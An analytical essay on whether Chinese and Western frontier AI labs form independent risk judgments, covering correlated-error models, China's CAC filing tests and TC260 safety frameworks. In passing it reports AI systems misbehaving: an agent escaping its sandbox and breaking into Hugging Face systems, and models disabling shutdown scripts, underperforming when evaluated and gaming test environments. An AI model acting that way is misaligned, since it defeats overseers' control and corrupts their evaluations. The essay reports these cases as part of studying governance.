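# Whether Chinese and Western frontier AI labs form independent judgments about risk

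## What it means for two labs to judge risk independently

A frontier lab is a developer whose general-purpose AI models are at or near the highest capability available. The best-known frontier labs are American or Chinese. Before releasing a model, a lab judges its risk by estimating how dangerous it is and deciding whether that danger is acceptable. Labs in the two countries work under different laws, commercial pressures and political authorities, but their researchers read many of the same papers and run many of the same tests. So if an American lab and a Chinese lab both call a kind of model safe, they may agree because they relied on the same research, not because they reached the same judgment independently.

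A second lab's safety check tells us more if its mistakes are independent of the first lab's, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, that a lab misses the danger 10 per cent of the time, and that it wrongly flags a safe model 10 per cent of the time. If one lab clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If a second lab also clears it, and its mistakes are independent of the first lab's, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. If the second lab only repeats the first lab's judgment, the chance stays at 2.7 per cent.

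The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models respectively. Among the Chinese labs, DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for models that cost far less to run than their rivals. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) describes the newest, Qwen4-Max, as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which Chinese sources call Zhipu, makes the GLM series and released GLM-5.4 in November 2026, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a survey of that month in AI by the state news agency Xinhua. MiniMax works on models that handle text, images, video and sound together, such as H3, which Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026) reported in July.

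Several of these companies publish their models as open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and calls it the largest open model in the world. Alibaba, however, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private and promised smaller versions of the series later. The difference matters a lot for judging risk, because a developer can switch off a service but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

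Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and is one way a fault in one lab's model can spread to another lab's. Frontier risk is severe danger from highly capable AI, mainly help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

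### When the most optimistic lab decides

Any one of these labs can release a dangerous model without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations like this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm, so it sprays and the planet cools. They named this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor's estimate.

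Their model has N actors and an action whose true value, V*, is negative. No actor knows V*. Each one sees V* plus an error, and acts if the sum is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each actor then acts wrongly with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of the action is −1, p is about 16 per cent. With four such actors, P is about 50 per cent.

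All the actors in this model want the common good, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The trouble is that when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns groups of people who are right more often than not and whose errors are uncorrelated. As such a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, but its highest estimate moves further above it.

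An actor who understands the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by asking what the action would be worth if everybody else had judged it harmful. In a version of the model where the action's true value varies around zero, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues generalise the idea into a principle of conformity, under which actors hold back from acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. One way to hold back is to obey existing law. They point out that this fails across borders, since the nation that views an action most favourably is also the most likely to permit it. Labs in the United States and China are in roughly that position.

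*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, emphasizing the original paper's concession that history does not clearly support conformity, since much progress began with people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that lone successes may be more memorable than lone failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to benefit them. This disagreement about whether to restrain lone actors does not affect the arithmetic.

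The formula multiplies together N factors of (1 − p), which is valid only if each actor's error is independent of the others'. In a footnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) allow that real actors probably have "non-independent information" and that a model of them would be far more complex. If every lab makes exactly the same errors, there is in effect one actor, and P equals p however many labs exist. The strength of the curse among AI labs therefore depends on how independent their judgments are.

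### Errors that are unrelated given the truth

Two judgments are independent when their errors are unrelated, so that one lab's being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. The comparison has to hold the true risk fixed. Two competent labs will usually agree, because both respond to the same facts, and nobody should want less agreement of that sort. Dependence shows up in the mistakes. For a model that really is dangerous, independence means that

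P(both labs miss it) = P(lab A misses it) × P(lab B misses it).

This sense of independence is narrower than the everyday one, in which a lab is independent if nobody tells it what to think. Two labs that have never communicated can make strongly related errors because their staff learned from the same papers. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion and hold that the right one depends on the causal network through which people interact and form their views, including the evidence they perceive in common. Contact between labs doesn't prove that their errors are related, either. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that common influences on voters, such as a leader whom many of them follow, do not easily rule independence in or out. A list of contacts between American and Chinese labs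 would settle little without evidence about whether a given contact or shared source produces shared mistakes.

It can do so in two ways.

### Common causes

A common cause is a shared paper, test, dataset or belief that pushes several judgments towards the same error. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information (2021)* gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. A fault in that dataset affects all of them, even though each consultant may interpret the data differently and make different mistakes.

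Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a widely used safety test fails to reveal the danger in one dangerous model out of ten, and that each of two labs misreads the test result 2 per cent of the time. Each lab then misses a dangerous model 11.6 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in 1.3 per cent of cases. Because they rely on the same test, both miss it in 9.6 per cent of cases, so reading the result separately hardly helps.

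Experts' opinions in other fields are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects measurements of this, where 1 means a perfect correlation. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of medical judgment found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, of economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96, and of sports forecasting 0.84 to 0.97. Some of this correlation must come from experts all tracking the truth, so the numbers don't measure shared error alone. The usual explanations for the rest are that experts see the same data, have similar training and use similar tools, all of which could apply to AI labs.

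In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available evidence and adds random noise. If two experts see the same evidence and weight every piece equally, their opinions have a correlation of 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. When δ is 0.25, the correlation is 0.8. Noise alone can therefore make two opinions differ. A lab will look more independent when careless testing makes its verdicts differ from everyone else's, but that independence should not count in its favor.

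Shared sources can also lead to double counting. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance (2026)* describes earlier work on networks whose members repeatedly exchange estimates. Information that one member supplied can return to it as part of another member's estimate, and the first member then counts it again as new support. A lab runs the same risk when it publishes a test and later takes reassurance from a foreign lab's good score on it.

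### Deference

Deference means adopting another party's judgment, or waiting to see what happens to that party, instead of forming one's own judgment. It can be rational, and the two standard models of it, from 1992, assume that everyone reasons perfectly.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each person also gets a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person with a hint for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can tell that the first had a hint for A. That hint cancels their own hint for B, which leaves only the original odds, so they go to A as well. They would have gone there whatever their hint was, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and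 faces the same problem. Everyone eats at A, although the hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, introduced the term "informational cascade" for a situation in which people's actions no longer depend on their private information. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people did but not why. If the first two both adopt, the third adopts even with a bad signal, and so does everyone after that. If p is 0.7, the group ends up in the wrong cascade about 25 per cent of the time, according to their formulas. One person acting alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a long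 line of people who watch each other barely improves on one person. Nine people who took a majority vote on their separate signals would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. A review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, still described the effect of a cascade as a "complete blockage of learning".

In the 1992 model, lasting cascades form when people see only each other's actions. If later people could also see the earlier signals, contrary evidence would accumulate in public and eventually change what people do. An AI lab that publishes a detailed account of what it tested and found is sharing something much closer to a signal than a release date, which is an action. Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in one knows that it rests on little evidence, so a small piece of new public information can reverse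 it.

The cascade model fits labs imperfectly. In it, people decide in a fixed order and all face the same costs and benefits, whereas labs choose when to decide and stand to gain different amounts. A lab may also defer without copying a rival's judgment, by letting the rival encounter a danger first. Bikhchandani and colleagues also list other reasons why people act alike: punishment for deviants, gains from doing what others do, a preference for conformity, and communication. Labs that release similar models within weeks of each other may be in a cascade, or they may all be afraid of losing customers.

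Deference and a common cause can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. A lab that defers may have good evidence of its own that never affected its decision, and publishing that evidence would help everyone. If labs instead share a blind spot, they have no unused evidence to publish, so somebody has to build a different test.

### Estimates, accuracy and thresholds

A judgment can be independent without being accurate. A coin toss is independent of every lab's opinion but carries no information about risk. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined forecasts by expert panels where the true answer later became known, and concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

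Still, a less accurate lab can sometimes add more than a more accurate one. Broomell and Budescu present a formula by Robin Hogarth for the accuracy of an average opinion, measured as its correlation with the truth. For J experts with average individual accuracy v and average correlation r between them, the accuracy of the average is v × √(J/(1 + (J − 1)r)). As an illustration, if a lab with an accuracy of 0.6 is paired with an equally accurate lab and the correlation between them is 0.9, their average has an accuracy of 0.62. If the first lab is instead paired with a weaker one, with an accuracy of 0.5, and the correlation is only 0.3, the average reaches 0.68. So even if Chinese labs were found to test less thoroughly than American ones, their judgments could still be useful to an American reader, provided that they test differently.

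A lab's risk threshold is the level of estimated danger above which it will not release a model, and it is separate from the estimate itself. Suppose two labs both estimate a 2 per cent chance that a model will cause a serious disaster. One has a threshold of 1 per cent and holds the model back, while the other has a threshold of 5 per cent and releases it. The labs make different decisions even though they agree about the risk. Now suppose that, with the same thresholds, the more cautious lab estimates the risk at 0.5 per cent and the other at 4 per cent. Both release the model, and an observer who saw only the releases would think the labs agreed about the risk, although one estimate is eight times the other.

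A lab's decision to release or withhold a model is weak evidence of what it believes about risk unless its threshold for acting is known. In the unilateralist's curse, all actors have the same aim and would act whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero, so only errors in their estimates can lead them to different decisions. Real labs have different aims, and a lab can also defer to others in its decision while keeping its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend something like this to actors who cannot settle a disagreement, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

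### How many opinions eight labs amount to

The literature on expert advice has a way to count opinions that overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is r, the effective number of opinions is

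n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error (its average squared size) by n. If the errors have a correlation of r, part of each error also appears in the others and does not average away, so the variance falls only by a factor of n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This factor is the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally accurate. It falls from n when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1, at which point averaging all the estimates is no more accurate than using one of them.

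In this formula, the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler called these upper limits "remarkably low". *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* uses the same formula for panels of AI models that grade other models' work, where adding more graders soon stops adding evidence.

If the errors of any two of four American labs had a correlation of 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, the four labs together would amount to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 1.29, independent opinions. Even an unlimited number of such labs would amount to no more than about 1.43.

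Adding four Chinese labs whose errors are just as closely correlated with one another makes eight labs and 28 pairs, 12 between labs in the same country and 16 between labs in different countries. The average correlation over all the pairs can stand in for r, and it now depends on the correlation between the two groups. If errors across the two groups are uncorrelated, the average is 0.3 and the eight labs amount to 2.58 independent opinions, twice as many as the American labs alone. If the correlation across the groups is 0.6, the average rises to 0.64 and the eight labs amount to 1.45 independent opinions.

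| Correlation between the errors of an American and a Chinese lab | Effective number of opinions from all eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 (the same as within each country) | 1.36 |

At 0.6 the four Chinese labs add only 0.16 of an opinion, but the total of 1.45 is still slightly more than any number of further American labs of the same kind could reach. Across most of the table's range, the Chinese labs add something but less than a full second opinion, so the question of whether they judge risk independently rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

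The effective number assumes that errors centre on zero, so it doesn't account for a bias that every lab shares. If all eight are too optimistic by the same amount, averaging their estimates does not reduce the optimism. The effective number also describes typical errors, which makes it a poor guide to the rare cases in which every lab is wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers (2026)* reports a simulation of such cases, using panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. With independent errors, the whole panel would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. A mild dependence, with a correlation of 0.2 in the variables that drive the advisers' answers, raised this to about one in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to one in 66. On those questions the advisers would all agree, so a user would have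 no hint that they were wrong. For severe dangers, the chance of a shared error may matter more than the average error, because one shared miss could be enough to cause the harm.

### When independence helps and when it hurts

Independence can also increase risk, as it does in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of the eight labs has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a particular kind of dangerous model. If their errors are identical, they all release it or none does, so the chance of a wrong release is 10 per cent, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases it is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57 per cent.

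The result reverses if the labs pool their judgments. Suppose no lab may release such a model unless at least five of the eight think it is safe. The chance of a wrong release is still 10 per cent if the labs' errors are identical, but it falls to about 0.04 per cent if their errors are independent.

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong release if errors are identical | Chance of a wrong release if errors are independent |
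|---|---|---|
| Any one lab, acting alone | 10% | 57% |
| At least five of the eight labs | 10% | 0.04% |

Independence helps when somebody combines the labs' judgments but hurts when each lab acts on its own. American and Chinese labs don't vote on releases, so the upper row of the table is closer to their situation. Open weights can't be recalled, so one lab's mistake is enough to make a dangerous model permanently available. Even so, this is a poor reason for the labs to think more alike. The example fixes each lab's chance of missing a danger at 10 per cent, but in practice a lab that discovers a danger can tell the others, which lowers their chance of missing it. This only works if at least one lab was looking somewhere the others were not.

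In Banerjee's model, people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing what others chose, because those first choices would then reveal real information to everyone who came later. The equivalent for AI labs would be to test separately, compare results, and only then decide. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues favour a majority vote because it tends to reduce the group's bias, provided the members' biases are at least partly independent.

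### Three candidate answers

Chinese labs may judge risk independently of American labs. If they do, they would likely look for some dangers that American labs neglect or find problems that American tests miss, and they would likely misjudge different models. This is plausible because they operate under different laws and a different political authority. But a lab's judgments can also differ because it is inattentive, which would lower their correlation with other labs' judgments without adding information about risk.

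Chinese labs may instead repeat the Western judgment. In this case, their staff do their own work in good faith but use the same methods and tests as Western labs, perhaps on models they trained partly on the outputs of American models. Both groups would then tend to clear the same dangerous models, and their agreement would overstate the evidence for safety, as in the example of the shared test.

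The last possibility is that Chinese labs largely defer to American labs, whose releases they can watch, or to their own government. Their decisions would then change when the other party's did, regardless of what their own tests found. A lab may also be independent at one stage of a judgment but not at another. For example, it might test for a danger it learned about from abroad, get a result that nobody else has, and then set its release date in response to a competitor's launch.

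## The Chinese state's definition of AI safety and the tests it requires

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers usually separate the two, using "safety" for harm that comes from the system and "security" for attacks and hostile threats. *Anquan* appears in the name of TC260, the committee that writes China's main standards on AI safety, and in the title of the committee's best-known document on AI. The official English versions use "cybersecurity" in the name and "safety" in the title. The word also covers the security of the state, which in official usage starts with the Communist Party's hold on power.

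In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks of AI. One is a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Chen was also concerned about ideological security and weaknesses in critical systems.

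American labs mostly decide for themselves which severe dangers to list, and they don't include threats to the governing party. Chinese labs answer to a state that sets much of their list. This is the strongest institutional reason to expect the two groups to judge risk differently, but how much it matters depends on which dangers the state actually makes labs test for.

### How a lab files a model

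The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and its lead regulator of AI. The China Media Project, a research group, says the CAC is directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to file a generative AI service with the CAC before offering it to the public in mainland China if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers any general chatbot. To file, the company must register the service and show that it passes the required tests.

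The company first tests its own model and sends a write-up of the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews it before the central office decides. Officials also try the model themselves. Colville's *_China_Chatbot_26* cites Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, for an account of CAC staff repeatedly asking a new model about the most sensitive political topics of the day.

The rules don't cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, and some of the most worrying behaviour happens at that stage. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts how one of OpenAI's agents escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese model could do the same before its developer had filed anything.

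The process also covers open weights only in part. Colville points out that Chinese companies add extra controls to the models they host on their own websites and apps, and copies hosted elsewhere lack them. The CAC approves a service with those controls in place, so its approval is weaker evidence about the downloadable weights.

### The questions and the pass marks

The standard for filing is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, but a service must meet this one to pass filing. Each company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must address 31 risks and cover every kind of content and every language the service supports.

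The national standard developed from a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. The document divides the 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
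| Violations of personal rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers | 2 | 20 | 40 |

At least a fifth of a 2,000-question bank must therefore concern core socialist values. The share could be much higher, because the minimums add up to only 1,130 questions and the company decides how to distribute the other 870. The group isn't purely political, though, since it also covers violence, pornography and the promotion of terrorism.

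To pass under the 2024 document, a company must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. On a separate set of questions that tests refusals, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing by training a model to refuse any question about politics.

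A 90 per cent pass mark may be good enough for offensive or politically awkward answers, but it would be far too lenient for severe dangers, because an attacker can keep asking. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The list has no category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, so a lab could pass every part of the test without finding out whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. When the national standards came out in 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, noted that they still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

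The China Media Project examined sample questions that a key body in drafting the standard had helped write. These test, for instance, whether a model classifies advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power, and the democratisation of Taiwan as "undermining national unity". Uyghur cultural preservation falls under the same heading, so in 2025 the group asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and replied with stock statements about the government's work to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but also praised the government's work.

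Colville then asked DeepSeek's model the question five times. It gave the stock reply three times and a fairly neutral answer twice, even recommending the World Uyghur Congress, an outspoken critic of Beijing. A handful of prompts is thin evidence, but it suggests that a shared regulator hasn't made Chinese models behave identically, even on a subject where the state's wishes are plain.

### Frontier risks in official documents

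The state deals with frontier risk mainly in a separate series of documents, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies. A new version has come out each year since 2024. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, described the changes in a state television interview, carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Version 1.0 focused on flaws within AI systems and dangers in their use. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added wider effects on employment and ethics. Version 3.0, from September 2026, puts much more emphasis on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

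According to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Version 2.0 also discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than its predecessor. It warned, for example, about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people. American researchers more often use the phrase for an AI system that escapes its operators, so a translated Chinese document can seem to share that concern when it only uses the same words.

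The latest version of TC260's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), says in its preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress could exceed what humans can foresee and control. Among the risks of models themselves, it lists several that many American safety researchers would also name: breaking rules to complete a task, acquiring system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions.

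The list may look familiar because it partly comes from the same evidence. TC260 supports it with a short box of cases, which it attributes to "industry reports". In these cases, some models had altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others had detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. Models had also exploited faults in a test environment to raise their scores, and had broken into real systems outside it. TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles the Hugging Face incident. If Chinese officials learned about these dangers from American labs' accidents and publications, their list confirms that they find the reports credible, but it is much weaker evidence that they discovered the dangers independently.

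The CAC had given a similar warning two weeks earlier, at a press conference on 1 September 2026. According to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five risks. One was an "extreme" risk of losing control of AI. Wang referred to a run of incidents at "tech giants" in which agents had bypassed sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and attacked real systems. Another was misuse. Wang said AI makes it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics.

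AI Safety in China put both warnings in the headline of its next issue. But Wang described the biological danger as a possible breach of research ethics, which fits an improper gene-editing experiment at least as well as a weapon. Two weeks later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke in general terms about preventing misuse and pointed to the new framework, according to the business news service Yicai.

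### Guidance and law

None of these warnings obliges a lab to run a test. Wen, the legal scholar, described version 3.0 as guidance, not compulsory law, though regulators can use it as a "ruler" when they inspect a company. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC was in no hurry to make further binding law after issuing its rules on generative AI, and has instead kept its influence through TC260, including through the annual frameworks.

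The laws and regulations adopted since then mostly do not address frontier risk. AI Safety in China reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI imposes no new legal requirements. A regulation on AI companions, in force since July 2026, does bind companies, but it mainly targets services that simulate relationships, especially for minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers that regulation and a 90-page TC260 report on agents, which is research and creates no duties. Two groups of legal scholars have included extreme risks in their proposals for a general AI law, but it is unclear whether the government will ever pass one.

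TC260's guidance could still become firmer. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety, and its priorities for that year include standards on agents and on grading the risks of AI applications. AI Safety in China also describes a new benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI models. In February 2026 the academy added frontier risks to the benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in the benchmark, and according to the newsletter, it was unclear when the academy would test for the rest.

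Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China still lacked regular specialist testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of how well safety guardrails work (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Another official quoted in the same report said the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

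### Clark and the China Media Project

In July 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us". He was responding to a paper in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the city government, tested Chinese and Western models for similar hazards. Others had reached similar views, including Singer, who found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries, based on a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

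The China Media Project answered that this consensus was partly imaginary. Ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the CAC's standards, so by "AI safety" they probably meant the state's definition, which puts political security first. A company can't legally launch a model in China without passing the state's tests, whatever tests it runs privately. Colville added that the Shanghai paper was in English, appeared during a conference designed to impress foreigners, and didn't list politically sensitive information among the dangers, although the CAC's tests put it first.

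The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Clark's evidence was about what Chinese researchers choose to study, while the China Media Project's was about what the state compels companies to measure. Chinese researchers can care about loss of control while their employers spend most of their compliance budget on questions about Taiwan. Colville's own newsletter shows how varied the researchers' views are. For example, a paper from Fudan University and the Shanghai laboratory includes a test question on how to persuade a mother that boys may wear skirts.

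By late 2026 Clark's claim had become easier to defend. The self-accelerating trend, deceived evaluators and disabled shutdown scripts now appear in a document written under the CAC's guidance. Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory whose paper had prompted Clark's remark, chairs TC260's new working group and called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. There is also less reason to suspect that all this is for show abroad. The warning is just as plain in the Chinese text of the framework as in the English version, which Thorbecke sees as aimed at Western readers, and Wang Lihong made a similar point to the domestic press.

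The leadership's own level of concern is harder to establish. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" over AI, the first time he is known to have done so. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech noted that "controllable" has long been a favourite word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The contributor doubted that the leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match its developers' intentions. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker judged that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the government hadn't made up its mind. The September framework came after both comments. Its passages on models that hide their abilities are hard to read as being about censorship, but they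 reflect the views of TC260's experts, which Xi may not share.

Clark was roughly right about what worries Chinese experts, and the China Media Project's argument about the compulsory tests has held up well. Frontier risks now appear in speeches, guidance and a voluntary benchmark, but they are still not among the 31 risks that a company must address to file a chatbot.

### What the state adds to a lab's judgment

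The political part of filing is almost entirely independent of American judgment, since no American lab would write such a test. But it adds almost nothing to an American reader's estimate of frontier risk, because the results are mostly unrelated to that risk. There may be a little overlap, since training a model to refuse requests that promote terrorism could also make it less willing to explain how to build a bomb. The size of this effect can't be determined from a filing result.

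So far, the state has drawn attention to frontier risk more than it has produced evidence about it. Its experts rely on incidents reported by industry, and some of its documents have foreign co-authors. A report on AI safety for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, had one leader from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another from the University of Cambridge. It warned of risks to "even human survival", according to AI Safety in China. Such exchanges probably make Chinese officials better informed, but they also mean that warnings from Beijing and San Francisco may rest on the same few experiments.

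The government's attitude to foreign tests, by contrast, protects labs' independence. The last of Wang Lihong's five risks was "technological hegemony", which Wang said includes foreigners publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. A lab whose regulator says this has less reason to defer to an American evaluation, but it may also dismiss an American finding that is correct.

Filing guarantees that someone outside the company looks at the model before the public can use it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, credited Chinese rules in its December 2025 index with stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. A compulsory test raises the minimum standard, because even a careless company has to document something and show it to an official. This could make Chinese labs' judgments more reliable on the matters the rules cover,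 though not necessarily more independent.

The state can also influence how much risk a lab accepts, separately from how much risk it perceives. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in the same section where it calls for research on catastrophic risks. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). An official could agree with Anthropic about the size of a danger and still want Chinese labs to continue development.

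Having a single regulator also exposes every Chinese lab to the same source of error. Companies write their own test questions, but they all start from the same 31 risks, and many may borrow from the same published samples. If the CAC added a frontier test to the filing process, the labs would share that test's gaps too.

The invented figures from the previous section suggest that a common state test would reduce independence only slightly. In the case where the eight labs amount to 1.86 independent opinions, raising the correlation among the Chinese labs from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower the total to 1.74. If the Chinese labs stayed as varied as before, but the state took its tests from American sources and so raised the correlation between the two countries from 0.3 to 0.6, the total would fall to 1.45. For someone outside China, it is therefore worse if the regulator copies foreign tests than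 if it makes all Chinese labs take the same one.

TC260's working group may move towards more copying. At its first meeting, Zhou Bowen suggested exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. That would spare companies from repeating tests and might build some trust between governments. But one country might then not separately test a model that had passed in the other, and a danger that the first test missed would go unnoticed in both.

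## Safety commitments and risk frameworks in China and their Western sources

Chinese companies and researchers have also written voluntary documents on AI safety, some of which cover dangers that the filing tests do not. Most of these documents came after similar Western ones, so comparing them shows which Western ideas the Chinese documents keep, change or leave out.

The Western documents go back to late 2023. At that time, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own, the Preparedness Framework. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published an introduction to such frameworks in the same period. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, of which only Z.ai was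 Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks.

### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), an industry body that works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* seven months later. The first 17 companies to sign included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax, but not Moonshot. Several signatories, such as the phone operator China Mobile, are not frontier labs. The table compares the Chinese commitments with those in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

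| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated experts, before a release or update |
| Thresholds | Each company defines when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explains how it decided | Each company sets "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | No promise |
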